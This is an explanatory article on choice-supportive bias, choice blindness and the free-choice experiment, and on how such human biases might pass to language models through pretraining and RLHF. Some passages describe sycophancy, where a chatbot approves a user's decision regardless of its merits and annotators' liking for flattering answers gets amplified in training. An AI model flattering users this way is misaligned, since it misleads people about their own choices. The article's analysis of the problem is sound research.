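# Cognitive biases in human decisions and how they carry over to AI advice

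## Choice-supportive bias, its relatives, and how a model learns from people

Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to judge or remember an option more favourably, and the alternatives less favourably, because one chose it. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and researchers have recently looked for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from text and ratings that people produce, so they could pick up the bias and pass it back to the many people who now ask them for advice before making a decision.

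Suppose Anna is choosing between two flats, each a 20-minute walk from her office. The one on Mill Street gets the sun but has a damp bathroom. The one on Park Road has a large kitchen but sits above a noisy bar. She signs for Mill Street. Three weeks later, before she has moved in, a friend asks how the two compared. Anna has learned nothing new about either flat, but her memory of them may have shifted in favour of Mill Street. Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, sort such shifts into four types. In misattribution, Anna remembers the large kitchen but places it in the Mill Street flat. In fact distortion, she remembers the walk from Mill Street as 15 minutes, or the one from Park Road as 25. In false memory, she remembers Mill Street having a feature that neither listing mentioned, such as good insulation. In selective forgetting, she remembers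 that Mill Street gets the sun but forgets that its bathroom is damp.

She may also remember every detail of both listings correctly and still like Mill Street more, and Park Road less, than she did on the morning she signed. Lind and colleagues distinguish this change in liking from changes in memory, and detecting it requires different experiments, but both count as choice-supportive bias.

The word "because" limits the definition to the preference that the act of choosing adds. Anna signed for Mill Street since she already preferred it, so preferring it afterwards is no sign of bias. To isolate the effect of choosing, an experimenter needs a comparison, for instance with people who had a flat assigned to them.

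The distortion may help Anna by sparing her regret. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, grant this but note that it also harms accountability and learning from experience. One of their examples is a person who uses memories of past car purchases to advise a friend. Such advice can pass the bias from one person to another without a machine being involved.

### A standard and a direction

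A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard. For Anna's memory, the standard is the two listings, which still exist, so anyone can check her account against them. In other cases it may be logic or probability theory. A departure is systematic when the errors lean one way. If Anna mixed up features at random, sometimes to Mill Street's advantage and sometimes to Park Road's, her memory would be poor but not biased.

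Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, illustrate this with eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which usually works because distant objects do look blurrier. But relying on sharpness also means people predictably overestimate distances on hazy days and underestimate them on clear days.

It is harder to judge whether Anna is mistaken in how much she likes a flat. No document records how much she ought to like it, and tastes can change without anyone being mistaken. The best available standard is that signing a lease should not by itself change her valuation, because it gives her no new information about the flat. Tversky and Kahneman reject internal consistency as a sufficient test of judgements, since a gambler who expects tails after a run of heads can be consistent and still be wrong about coins. Anna also becomes more consistent by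 talking up Mill Street, so consistency cannot show whether she is right.

Some psychologists, most prominently Gerd Gigerenzer, object to much of this approach. They argue that many so-called biases are rules of thumb that serve people well in the situations they actually face and look like errors only against a textbook standard. The objection has less force when the standard is a written record of a plain fact, such as whether Mill Street has the large kitchen.

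Tversky and Kahneman also held that the biases they described do not come from wishful thinking, but choice-supportive bias may. Lind and colleagues review two families of explanation. On the emotional account, Anna wants to have chosen well and remembers accordingly. On the cognitive account, she has forgotten which flat had the kitchen, knows that she picked Mill Street, and infers that a good feature probably belonged to the flat she picked. The difference matters for a language model, which has no obvious counterpart to the fear of regret but could learn from text to go from "this option won" to "this option had the good features".

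### Neighbouring biases

Several other biases that are easy to mistake for choice-supportive bias can appear in the same search for a flat. Confirmation bias means seeking, or giving extra weight to, evidence that agrees with what one already believes. It doesn't require a choice. Anna shows it if she suspects early on that Mill Street is quiet and then visits only on a Sunday morning. Anchoring means that a number or answer seen beforehand pulls one's own estimate towards it. If the agent mentions a rent of £1,500, Anna's idea of a fair rent ends up closer to £1,500 than it otherwise would, even if the figure strikes her as absurd.

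Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one started it. After Anna has moved in and the damp has spread, she pays for a second round of repairs even though leaving would cost her less. Choice-supportive bias concerns her opinion of the flat rather than what she does next, but thinking too well of the flat would make the repairs look sensible.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong advice over one's own correct judgement or the available evidence. For example, Anna has timed the walk at 20 minutes but plans her mornings around a map app's estimate of 10. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. For example, Anna tells a chatbot that she has signed for Mill Street and asks whether that was wise. The chatbot approves, and would have approved just as warmly if she had signed for Park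 Road.

### How a language model learns from people

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers build the model in stages, each of which involves human judgement.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The study found that". The model might give a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. Training compares this forecast with the word that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If the word was "participants", the penalty is about 2.5 at 8%, and it would be about 0.7 at 50%. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output,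 to reduce the penalty, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Most of the text comes from the web. For example, 85.3% of Dolma, an openly released collection of three trillion tokens, comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages (Barolo, 2026).

Pretraining penalises a model for failing to predict what people wrote, whether or not they were right. People write reviews of phones they bought and defences of candidates they voted for. If these writers favour their own choices, a model that also favours those choices will predict their text better. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that a model fresh from pretraining tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including biased ones.

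Such a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on example requests and answers. People have to decide what a good answer looks like, and they often write it themselves. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists two limits of this human supervision: the people who provide it are not representative, and the data are almost entirely in English.

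Training on human feedback, or RLHF (short for reinforcement learning from human feedback), adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer. Coyne breaks it into four steps:

1. People, called annotators, rank several answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where more than one annotator ranked the same answers, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The developers use the rankings to fit a reward model, a second model that can give any answer a score.
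4. They adjust the language model so that it becomes more likely to produce answers with high scores.

In the usual version of the third step, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If annotators pick the answer that flatters the user 60 times in 100, that answer scores higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The last step then pushes the model towards higher-scoring answers, so a mild preference among annotators can become a strong one in the model. Developers usually limit this by adding a penalty for moving far from the earlier model.

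Coyne lists further decisions that developers make around these steps: whom to recruit as annotators, how to word the question, how to check the judgements, and how to combine them. A common check is whether annotators agree with each other. This catches careless work, and a majority vote cancels out random slips. But a bias shifts judgements in one direction, and many people may share it. If most annotators do, they will agree with each other and the majority vote will reflect the bias.

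Whether annotators' preference for agreeable answers is an error depends on their role. Coyne distinguishes annotators who supply evidence, such as whether an answer is true, from annotators who have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a model should behave. The preference makes evidence about truth unreliable, but when annotators have authority, it might simply be their decision about how the model should behave.

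Current practice blurs the stages somewhat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes training data that mixes public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Further training then aims at the values in a written constitution. The company also pays crowd workers to choose between answers. Synthetic data can pass on human judgement through a model that learned from people earlier, which makes it harder to trace where a given habit came from.

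After training, the context is what changes from one conversation to the next. It is the text a model can see when it answers, including its own earlier replies. The model produces one token, adds it to the context, and predicts the next from the whole. It usually draws tokens partly at random, according to their probabilities. Suppose Anna had pasted both listings into a chatbot before signing and asked which flat to take, and the model gave Mill Street a 55% probability and Park Road 45%. If it draws Mill Street, that answer becomes part of the context and can affect the reasons that follow and any later rating of the two flats. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the pick comes later, but whatever follows the pick can still depend on it.

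Within a conversation, this is all that having chosen means for a model, which makes the model easier to study than Anna. Her memory of the listings fades while they sit in a drawer, but the model's listings are still in the context, word for word, so forgetting is a less likely explanation if it misjudges them. An experimenter can also delete the model's pick or attribute it to someone else, which is much harder with a person.

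The type of bias also depends on who made the choice. A chatbot that talks up Mill Street because it recommended Mill Street shows choice-supportive bias. If it does so because Anna said she had signed the lease, it is being sycophantic.

### Four claims inside "transfer"

To say that a human bias transfers to AI advice is to make four claims at once:

1. People have the bias.
2. Models show it.
3. Models got it from human material, whether text, example answers or ratings.
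4. Advice from models passes it on to users.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Showing that people have the bias takes experiments that separate the effect of choosing from the reasons for the choice. Showing that models have it takes a comparable test on models, and a result for one model may not hold for another. To show that the bias came from human material, researchers have to change the material and see whether the bias changes with it, as some have done by swapping training data. To show that advice passes the bias on, they have to compare people who decide with and without an AI adviser, meaning a model whose output a person consults before making their own decision.

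Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A model might favour its own picks for reasons unrelated to biased human writers and still mislead Anna. Or it might learn a bias from human text that doesn't affect Anna's decision, because she reads the advice and ignores it. Someone who wants to protect Anna can start without knowing where the bias came from, but anyone who proposes to cure it by cleaning up the training text needs to know.

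Yet writers often assume that models get their biases from people. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) argues that, since models train on human-written text, their biases "can be seen as a negative legacy inherited from human data". *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) goes further and says that models have acquired the many biases of "the species that created them", and that training on human preferences may itself spread bias. This may well be right in many cases, but finding the same bias in people and models is weak evidence for it, because the match could have arisen in several different ways.

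Part of the trouble is the term "cognitive bias". *CogBias* (2026), which presents a standard set of tests for models, uses it for behaviour that resembles human bias, with no claim about the underlying process. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) likewise warns that a model can reproduce a human bias without simulating human thought. A model could also learn a bias from human text without sharing any of the process that produced it in the writers.

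In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) describe two ways a model can appear biased without copying a biased human preference. First, it may infer a preference from behaviour that reveals none. Choosing two US dollars over one yen, for example, reveals very little about how someone values the two currencies, but a model may treat the choice as a sign that people favour dollars as such. Second, it may copy a bias from text that explicitly describes it as a bias, such as a scientific paper. A model that overstates the merits of its own choices might therefore have learned to do so from people who do the same, or from psychologists who wrote about such people. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested trained models by placing texts in their context, so their evidence makes both routes plausible but cannot show whether models acquire biases in these ways during training.

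A simpler possible explanation is that many written arguments state a position and then support it. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to follow its choice of Mill Street with points in Mill Street's favour, and it could do so even if every author in the training text had weighed the options fairly. The output would look like choice-supportive bias and would draw on human writing, but the authors themselves would not have had that bias.

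## Remembering chosen and rejected options

To test whether choosing distorts memory, Mather and colleagues wrote the options themselves, so they knew exactly what people had read before choosing. In their roommate study, 77 students read about two people looking for a roommate, each with five good features and five bad ones. One, an aspiring engineer from England, was good at resolving conflicts and rarely in a bad mood, but sometimes bragged about their parents' wealth and often passed out drunk at parties. The other, an aspiring journalist from California, had many interests and was happy to lend out a car, but was easily annoyed and left dirty laundry around the room.

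The students circled the roommate they preferred and then worked on unrelated questionnaires for about 45 minutes. Next they saw all 20 features in mixed order, along with six new ones such as "snores at night". For each feature, they said whether it belonged to the first roommate, the second or neither. Researchers have since given language models a memory test too.

### Measuring the tilt

The number of correct answers does not reveal a bias. Suppose the Mill Street and Park Road listings each have five good and five bad features, and Anna and her colleague Ben both choose Mill Street. Later, each of them matches 16 of the 20 features to the right flat. Ben's errors cancel out, because he moves one good and one bad feature in each direction. Anna's errors all favour Mill Street, because she credits it with two of Park Road's good features and moves two of Mill Street's bad ones to Park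 Road.

| | Good features placed at Mill Street / Park Road | Bad features placed at Mill Street / Park Road | Correct | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 16 of 20 | 0 |
| Anna | 7 / 3 | 3 / 7 | 16 of 20 | 0.8 |

The raw score adds up the shares of features placed in Mill Street's favour and subtracts the shares placed against it:

(good at Mill Street + bad at Park Road) − (bad at Mill Street + good at Park Road)

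For Anna this is (0.7 + 0.7) − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.8, and for Ben it is (0.5 + 0.5) − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0. The highest possible score is 2.

A raw score above zero may have nothing to do with a person's choice. Perhaps Mill Street's good features are simply easier to remember, so that everyone's memory favours it. Mather and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score of all participants from each raw score, divided the result by the standard deviation, and reversed the sign for people who had chosen the second option. If the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, Anna's 0.8 becomes 1.0. Cara, who chose Park Road, has a raw score of 0.1. Her memory favours Mill Street slightly, but less than average, so her score is −0.4 before the reversal and 0.4 after it. If people's choices had no connection with their memories, these final scores would average zero.

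The scores averaged 0.35 in the roommate study. Mather and colleagues found 0.22 for a choice between job candidates, 0.22 for blind dates, and 0.44 when 172 other students took the roommate test after only five minutes. None of the four results is likely to be due to chance. In the last test, almost equal numbers of students chose each roommate, so a score of 0.44 means that the averages for the two sets of students were nearly 0.9 standard deviations apart. Students still matched most of the features they recognised to the correct option, from 74% to 95% depending on the scenario.

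The bias toward the chosen option came mainly from good features. In the first roommate study, the bias score was 0.45 for good features and 0.12 for bad ones. For blind dates, the score for bad features was −0.19, a bias against the chosen person, though not a reliable one. Students also remembered bad features better overall, which may have left less room for bias.

### Preference or belief?

Students' initial preferences might also explain these results. A student who liked the Californian from the start may have read that person's good features more closely, and so both chosen the Californian and remembered those features. In that case, the act of choosing would not have affected what the student remembered.

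The results for new features suggest that this is not the full explanation. "Easy to get along with" was on neither list, so no one could have dwelt on it while deciding. Yet in the job-candidate study and the larger roommate study, students who wrongly recognised new features tended to attribute them in ways that favoured the option they had chosen. Students in the other two studies showed no reliable bias of this kind.

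Lind and colleagues review a follow-up by the same team in which some students chose between pairs of houses, roommates and cars, while the experimenters assigned options to the rest. About 45 minutes later, the choosers' memories favoured what they had chosen, with an average score of 0.10. The other group scored −0.07, too close to zero to show a bias in either direction, so simply having an option, at least in imagination, did not make students remember it more favourably. They did remember their assigned option better than the alternative, but that included its bad features.

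But people who are assigned an option didn't choose it and may not have preferred it either, so the follow-up fits both explanations. Lind and colleagues describe a further experiment, by Benney and Henkel, that helps to separate them. Some participants believed that their assigned option was in their best interest, although the assignment was random. Their memories were biased towards it about as much as those of people who had chosen for themselves. This isn't strictly choice-supportive bias, because they had made no choice, but like choosers they had a reason to think that their option was the better one. A recommendation from a trusted adviser might have the same effect, but the experiment did not include one.

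Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, studied people who misremembered what they had chosen. In their first experiment, 80 students made five choices and returned two days later. Fifty misremembered at least one choice, naming the option they had rejected. In those cases, their memories favoured the option they thought they had chosen, with a score of 0.56. The score was 0.28 for choices they remembered correctly, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

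This leaves cause and effect unclear. Someone who vividly remembers the rust on a black car might conclude that she must have rejected it, and the same memory could influence her other answers about the car. So in a second experiment, Henkel and Mather manipulated which options people believed they had chosen. Sixty-one students made the same five choices. When they returned a week later, one option in each pair was already circled, and the experimenters told them that the circle marked their own choice. This was true for the first pair, which served only to build trust, and for two of the other four, but false for the remaining two.

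Only four students said that they had chosen differently. Nine more left a question about their reasons blank, most of them for every pair, which looks more like forgetting or laziness than suspicion. Henkel and Mather dropped all 13 to be safe and analysed the other 48.

Students' memories favored the circled option whether or not they had chosen it. The score was 0.47 after a true reminder and 0.50 after a false one. If the original preference had determined the scores, the second would have been negative, since the circled option was the one the student had turned down a week earlier. If preference and belief had both mattered a good deal, it would have been positive but clearly smaller than the first. The standard errors, 0.08 and 0.11, are large enough that the original preference could have had a small effect, but belief at the time of remembering accounted for most of the bias.

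The students also rated how clearly they remembered each feature. They gave higher ratings to features they had assigned in a way that favoured their supposed choice, even when the feature was new and the memory had to be false (3.02 against 2.77 on a five-point scale). A person therefore can't reliably catch these errors by judging how vivid a memory feels.

### Working out where a memory came from

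The leading explanation for misattribution is the cognitive account, in which Anna uses her choice to infer which option had a good feature. Psychologists treat this as a case of source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a remembered detail came from. They rely partly on whatever else comes to mind, such as the view from the kitchen window, and partly on general knowledge. People usually pick the option with more good features, so Anna's guess is sensible. In these experiments, however, both options have equally many good features, so such guesses produce errors that favor the chosen option.

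This would explain why people's memories don't favour an option assigned to them at random, and why a false reminder of what they chose produces as much bias as a true one. It also predicts that the bias should be strongest when people remember the features but not which option had them. In Henkel and Mather's second experiment, students recognised about 80% of the features but often attributed them to the wrong option.

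Henkel and Mather reject the distinction between guessing and memory here, arguing that all remembering involves some judgement about where a thought came from. Their students said they remembered making the false choices about as clearly as the true ones, so it didn't feel like guessing to them.

This account does not require Anna to fear regret. The bias appeared even though the choices were hypothetical, which Mather and colleagues take as a sign that it does not depend on strong emotion, though they expect emotion to increase it. A study that Lind and colleagues review gives some support for that expectation. Young adults who had thought about their feelings towards the options later showed more of the bias than others did, although they remembered the features equally well. Real decisions could strengthen or weaken the bias, because people have more reason to defend them but usually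 also remember them in more detail.

### Choice blindness

Henkel and Mather's students accepted a false account of a choice they had made a week before, but in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to accept one within seconds of choosing. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

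Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 switches, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who mentioned a switch afterwards or picked out a switched photograph when asked. Even with dissimilar faces and unlimited time to choose, participants immediately noticed at most 27% of the switches. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. When they described the trick to participants who had noticed nothing, presenting it as a different experiment, 84% believed they would have spotted it.

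Most people had no trouble explaining the choice they hadn't made. Independent raters judged these explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real choices. Some people mentioned a feature that only the switched face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others mentioned a feature of their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the switched photograph looked solemn. A fluent justification, like those in product reviews, may therefore be a poor record of what led to the choice.

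The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched samples of jam and tea after participants had chosen but before they tasted or smelled a sample again. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Low detection rates may partly reflect reluctance to speak up, so the 13% is better read as the share of switches that people challenged on the spot than as the share they noticed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments with 64 people that measured pupil size during a computer version of the task, since pupils widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened on switched trials whether or not the person reported anything, and participants later identified some switches that they had let pass. The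 paper concludes that people often notice and keep quiet. But wider pupils do not prove that people consciously noticed a switch, and in the first experiment only 11 people supplied pupil data for switches that they never reported, even afterwards. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*).

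The same reluctance could have affected Henkel and Mather's second experiment, where some students may have doubted the circle but gone along with it. Nobody misled the students in the first experiment, though. They misremembered their choices on their own, and their memories showed the same bias.

### Uneven evidence for the four types

Lind and colleagues searched for studies in which people chose between options with several features and then took a memory test on those features. By July 2017 they had found only twelve papers that met their criteria. The evidence for their four types of misremembering is very uneven.

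| Type | What the studies found | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Nine papers found it, mostly as good features credited to the chosen option | Solid, when people sort features from a list |
| Fact distortion | Two papers found it, mostly as better figures for the favoured option | Limited |
| False memory | People credited new features on the test to the option they chose | Meagre and indirect |
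| Selective forgetting | Some scenarios showed it, for good features only | Weak |

Even the nine papers on misattribution are not fully independent, since Mather or Henkel co-wrote five of them. The two papers on fact distortion disagree about when it happens. One team traced it to biased reading before the decision, as people began to favour one apartment, which would mean that choosing did not cause it. The other team let participants consult the facts while deciding which of two patients should have surgery, and concluded that the distortion came after the decision.

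False memories are hard to establish with a list of features, because the list suggests the features to people. Someone who ticks "good insulation" for Mill Street may only be guessing. Mentioning it unprompted would be clearer evidence of a false memory. None of the twelve papers tested for false memories by asking people to recall the options without a list.

Some of the evidence for selective forgetting comes from Mather and colleagues. For example, students who chose the first blind date recognized 83% of that person's good features and 65% of the other person's. This pattern did not appear in the job-candidate study or the first roommate study, or for bad features in any scenario.

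Depping and Freund tested for selective forgetting by having younger and older adults choose between travel packages in one experiment and between hospitals for surgery in another. Seven minutes later, participants recalled what they could without a list, and their choices did not bias what they remembered. The type of test may explain this result. A list makes people decide about every feature, including those they can't match to an option, while free recall lets them leave such features out. That would fit the source-monitoring account, but Lind and colleagues found no study that had compared the two tests properly. The difference matters outside the laboratory because when a friend asks Anna how the two flats compared, she has to recall their features without a list.

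## The free-choice experiment: does choosing change liking?

Anna's liking for the flats, unlike her memory of them, has no written record to check it against, so psychologists compare how much people say they like things before and after a choice. Jack Brehm introduced the standard method, the free-choice experiment, in 1956. It has three steps:

1. A person rates a set of items, such as kitchen appliances, for attractiveness.
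2. She chooses between two items that she rated equally or nearly so, often with the promise that she can keep the one she picks.
3. She rates all the items again.

On average, people rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected item lower. Psychologists add the rise to the fall and call the total the spread. If someone rates a kettle and a toaster 5 each, takes the kettle, and then rates them 6 and 4, the spread is 2. Later experiments found the same pattern for posters, foods, jobs and political candidates. For half a century, most psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

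### Spread without any change in liking

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen showed that the experiment can produce spread even when nobody's preferences change. Their argument requires only that ratings measure liking imperfectly and that people tend to choose what they like, and few people would dispute either.

Suppose Ben's true liking stays at 6 for the kettle and 4 for the toaster throughout the experiment. On the first rating, he scores the kettle slightly too low and the toaster slightly too high, giving both a 5. The experimenter concludes that he likes them equally and offers him a choice between them. Ben picks the kettle because he prefers it. When he rates the items again, he has no reason to repeat the same errors, so his ratings move back towards 6 and 4. The experimenter records a spread of 2, just as if choosing the kettle had made Ben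 like it more.

Random slips don't cancel out over many people, because the experimenter uses the choice to decide which item's rise in rating counts as positive. If Ben had picked the toaster by mistake, the same second ratings would have given a spread of −2. But he makes that mistake less than half the time. If he picks the kettle in 80% of cases, the expected spread is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. It would be zero only if his choices were unrelated to his preferences.

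The same mistake is easier to see in an experiment that Chen and Risen discuss, in which four-year-olds chose between stickers. Each child had three stickers that she seemed to like equally. She chose one of the first two, A over B, and then chose between the rejected B and the third sticker, C. Children took B only 37% of the time, compared with 53% when the experimenter had handed them A. This difference can be mistaken for evidence that rejecting B made the children like it less. A child who takes A over B has shown that B is probably not her favourite. Three orders of preference put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and B beats C in only one of them. So if the children's preferences had not changed, they would have taken B about a third of the time, which is close to the observed 37%.

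The flaw also undermines evidence for the idea that hard choices cause discomfort, which people relieve by changing their minds. Psychologists had long treated the larger spread after hard choices than after easy ones as a sign of this. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences who rated 80 items, chose between pairs and rated the items again. Choices between equally rated items still produced plenty of spread, while easy choices between a good item and a bad one produced hardly any.

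Chen and Risen also offered a general proof that the flaw always produces positive spread, but in 2015 Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof was wrong. Its conclusion holds when the first two ratings are equal, as Ben's were. When they differ, the first ratings may exaggerate the gap. If Ben's true liking is 6 for the kettle and 5 for the other item, but he first rates them 7 and 4, the gap will tend to shrink from 3 to 1 on the second rating. If he chose the kettle, the spread is then −2. Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that the flaw alone should have produced frequent negative results, so decades of positive ones point to a real effect, unless researchers left the negative ones unpublished. This is a fair point about widely separated pairs, but experimenters usually offered people closely rated pairs, where false positive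 spread is most likely.

### Repairing the experiment

One way to correct the problem is to measure the false spread and subtract it. Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the two prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half the students chose before the second ranking. The other half chose after it, so their choice revealed their preferences but could not have influenced either ranking.

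The spread was 2.20 places among students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 among those who chose after it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and most of the apparent effect was there before the choice. Chen and Risen also analysed the data in a traditional way. They dropped students in the first group who had picked the lower-ranked print but kept everyone in the second. Earlier researchers had to keep everyone in their control groups because they never learned what those people would have chosen. This analysis produced a statistically significant "effect" of choosing.

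Perhaps the choice had mattered too little, because students made 12 choices and expected to receive only one of the posters they picked. In a second study, 100 students knew they would get the print they chose. This time the spread was 1.94 places for those who had already chosen and 0.94 for those who had not. The difference suggests that choosing had some effect, although it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

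Another fix is to make sure that preferences can't guide the choice. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told 21 people that they were taking part in a study of subliminal decisions. Participants first rated 80 holiday destinations. Then, on each trial, the screen showed only nonsense strings such as "%^!x", but participants believed that two destination names had flashed up too briefly to read. They pressed a button to choose the left or the right one. Two destinations then appeared, usually ones the participant had rated equally, with a star above the one on the side they had picked.

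People then rated the starred destinations higher than before, while their ratings of the rejected ones stayed the same. In two further experiments, with 39 other people, a computer openly made the choice, and neither option's ratings changed reliably. This matches the memory studies, where random assignment produced no bias.

The blind-choice effect was small, though, at roughly a tenth of a point or less on a six-point scale. Ratings of chosen destinations rose significantly, but that change was not significantly different from the change for rejected ones by the usual two-sided test. Sharot told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Current Decisions Shape Your Future Preferences*, that the effect was much smaller than in experiments where people can see what they are choosing. This gap would be expected if ordinary free-choice experiments mix a real effect with a false one.

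The card trick from the choice-blindness studies is another way around the problem because it gives people a "choice" that goes against their stated preference. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) used it in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* to test whether people who accept the wrong face come to like it more. Izuma and Murayama count the result among the sounder evidence that choices change preferences.

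### How large is the real effect?

Izuma and Murayama combined the first four results from repaired designs and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier review of traditional studies had found 0.61. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman analysed 43 studies free of the flaw, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and they found no sign that unpublished failures explained it.

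For a comparison between two groups, an effect of 0.40 means that about 61% of the time, a randomly picked person who has chosen would show more spread than one who has not. Chance would give 50%. So choosing does seem to change liking, but by less than the older studies suggested, and you couldn't confidently detect the change in a single person.

It is less clear how long the change lasts. A team that again included Sharot retested people after three years, using choices made at the end of the study as the control. Izuma and Murayama point out that the team did not report a significant difference from this control at three years. They add that people may choose more or less consistently after that long, which would change the amount of false spread and make the comparison unreliable.

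Some choices seem to have no effect on liking. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a large experiment with lotteries that paid real money. Participants first chose between a target lottery and one that was plainly better or plainly worse. A plainly worse lottery might have the same odds but a top prize 20p lower. Random assignment determined which kind they saw, and therefore whether they would choose or reject the target. They then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse.

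People who had chosen the targets later took them about as often as people who had rejected them. If choosing something is enough to make people like it, those who had chosen the targets should have taken them more often. Among the 586 people who never picked a plainly worse lottery, the averages were 6.05 times out of eight for those who had chosen the targets and 6.02 for those who had rejected them. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had planned the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the average that Enisman and colleagues found.

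This is good evidence that choosing alone is not enough to produce the bias, at least for gambles with stated odds and prizes. It is weaker evidence about Anna's choice, because she had to give up a large kitchen to get the sun. The main explanations of the bias each rely on the choice involving a sacrifice, revealing the person's tastes, or both, and taking the lottery that pays more does neither.

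### Why choosing might change liking

The oldest explanation is dissonance reduction. According to the psychologist Leon Festinger, people feel an unpleasant tension, called cognitive dissonance, when their thoughts and actions conflict. Anna signed for Mill Street, but she knows about its damp bathroom and the large kitchen she turned down. She can't easily undo the lease, so she relieves the tension by coming to think that the damp is minor and the kitchen was nothing special. Lee and Holyoak (2023) describe this as the common interpretation of spread. Dissonance reduction predicts more change after close choices than after easy ones, and more when the choice has consequences. It also predicts no change when a computer chooses, since the person has done nothing that conflicts with her views.

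Self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s, explains the change in liking without the tension. People often have no direct access to the reasons for their behaviour, so they work out their own tastes much as they would someone else's. Anna sees that she took Mill Street and concludes that she must care a lot about sunlight. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* supports this view with the switched-jam experiment, in which people seemed to infer their reasons from what they believed they had chosen.

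This theory also fits the blind-choice results. Participants thought their button presses expressed an unconscious preference, so they had a reason to update their ratings, whereas they could learn nothing about themselves from a computer's random pick. The lottery result fits too, because almost everyone prefers more money.

Memory should help distinguish the two theories. If people infer their tastes from their choices, they need to remember what they chose, whereas a change in liking that relieves tension could last after the choice is forgotten. A well-known experiment found spread in patients with amnesia, which seemed to count against self-perception, but it used the traditional design. As Izuma and Murayama note, that design can produce spread in people who have not yet made their choice, so finding it in people who have forgotten their choice is only weak evidence against self-perception.

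A third explanation comes from research on vision. In 2007, Mehrdad Jazayeri and Anthony Movshon showed people a cloud of moving dots, of which 3%, 6% or 12% moved in a common direction. People first decided whether this direction lay to the left or right of a reference mark. On a random 30% of trials, they then turned an arrow to show the exact direction. They tended to point the arrow to the side they had just picked, but too far from the reference mark, and the error was larger when fewer dots moved together.

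Stocker and Simoncelli (2008), in *A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception*, which they first presented in 2007, explain this with a self-consistency model. Imagine that, given what a viewer saw, the true direction could be anywhere from 8 degrees left of the mark to 12 degrees right, with every angle equally likely. There is a 60% chance that it lies to the right, where the average is 6 degrees, and a 40% chance that it lies to the left, where the average is 4 degrees. The best estimate weighs both possibilities:

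0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2 degrees to the right

According to the model, however, a viewer who has just answered "right" stops considering the left. She treats a 60% probability of rightward motion as 100% and estimates 6 degrees. With weaker motion, the possible range might run from 18 degrees left to 22 right. The best estimate would still be 2 degrees, but she would estimate 11. The model reproduces the larger errors that people made when the dots were harder to read.

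It also explains a version of the experiment where people decided whether the dots were moving towards the mark or in the opposite direction. These directions are so far apart that ruling one out hardly changes the estimate of the other, and the human data Stocker and Simoncelli examined showed no significant bias.

An objection like Chen and Risen's applies here. Whatever made the dots look rightward when the viewer decided could also affect her estimate, even if the decision itself had no influence. *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference* analyzes this possibility and finds that a viewer who handled the two tasks separately, using a noisy memory of the image, would contradict herself far more often than people do. A further experiment indicated that people rely on their earlier decision as if it were correct.

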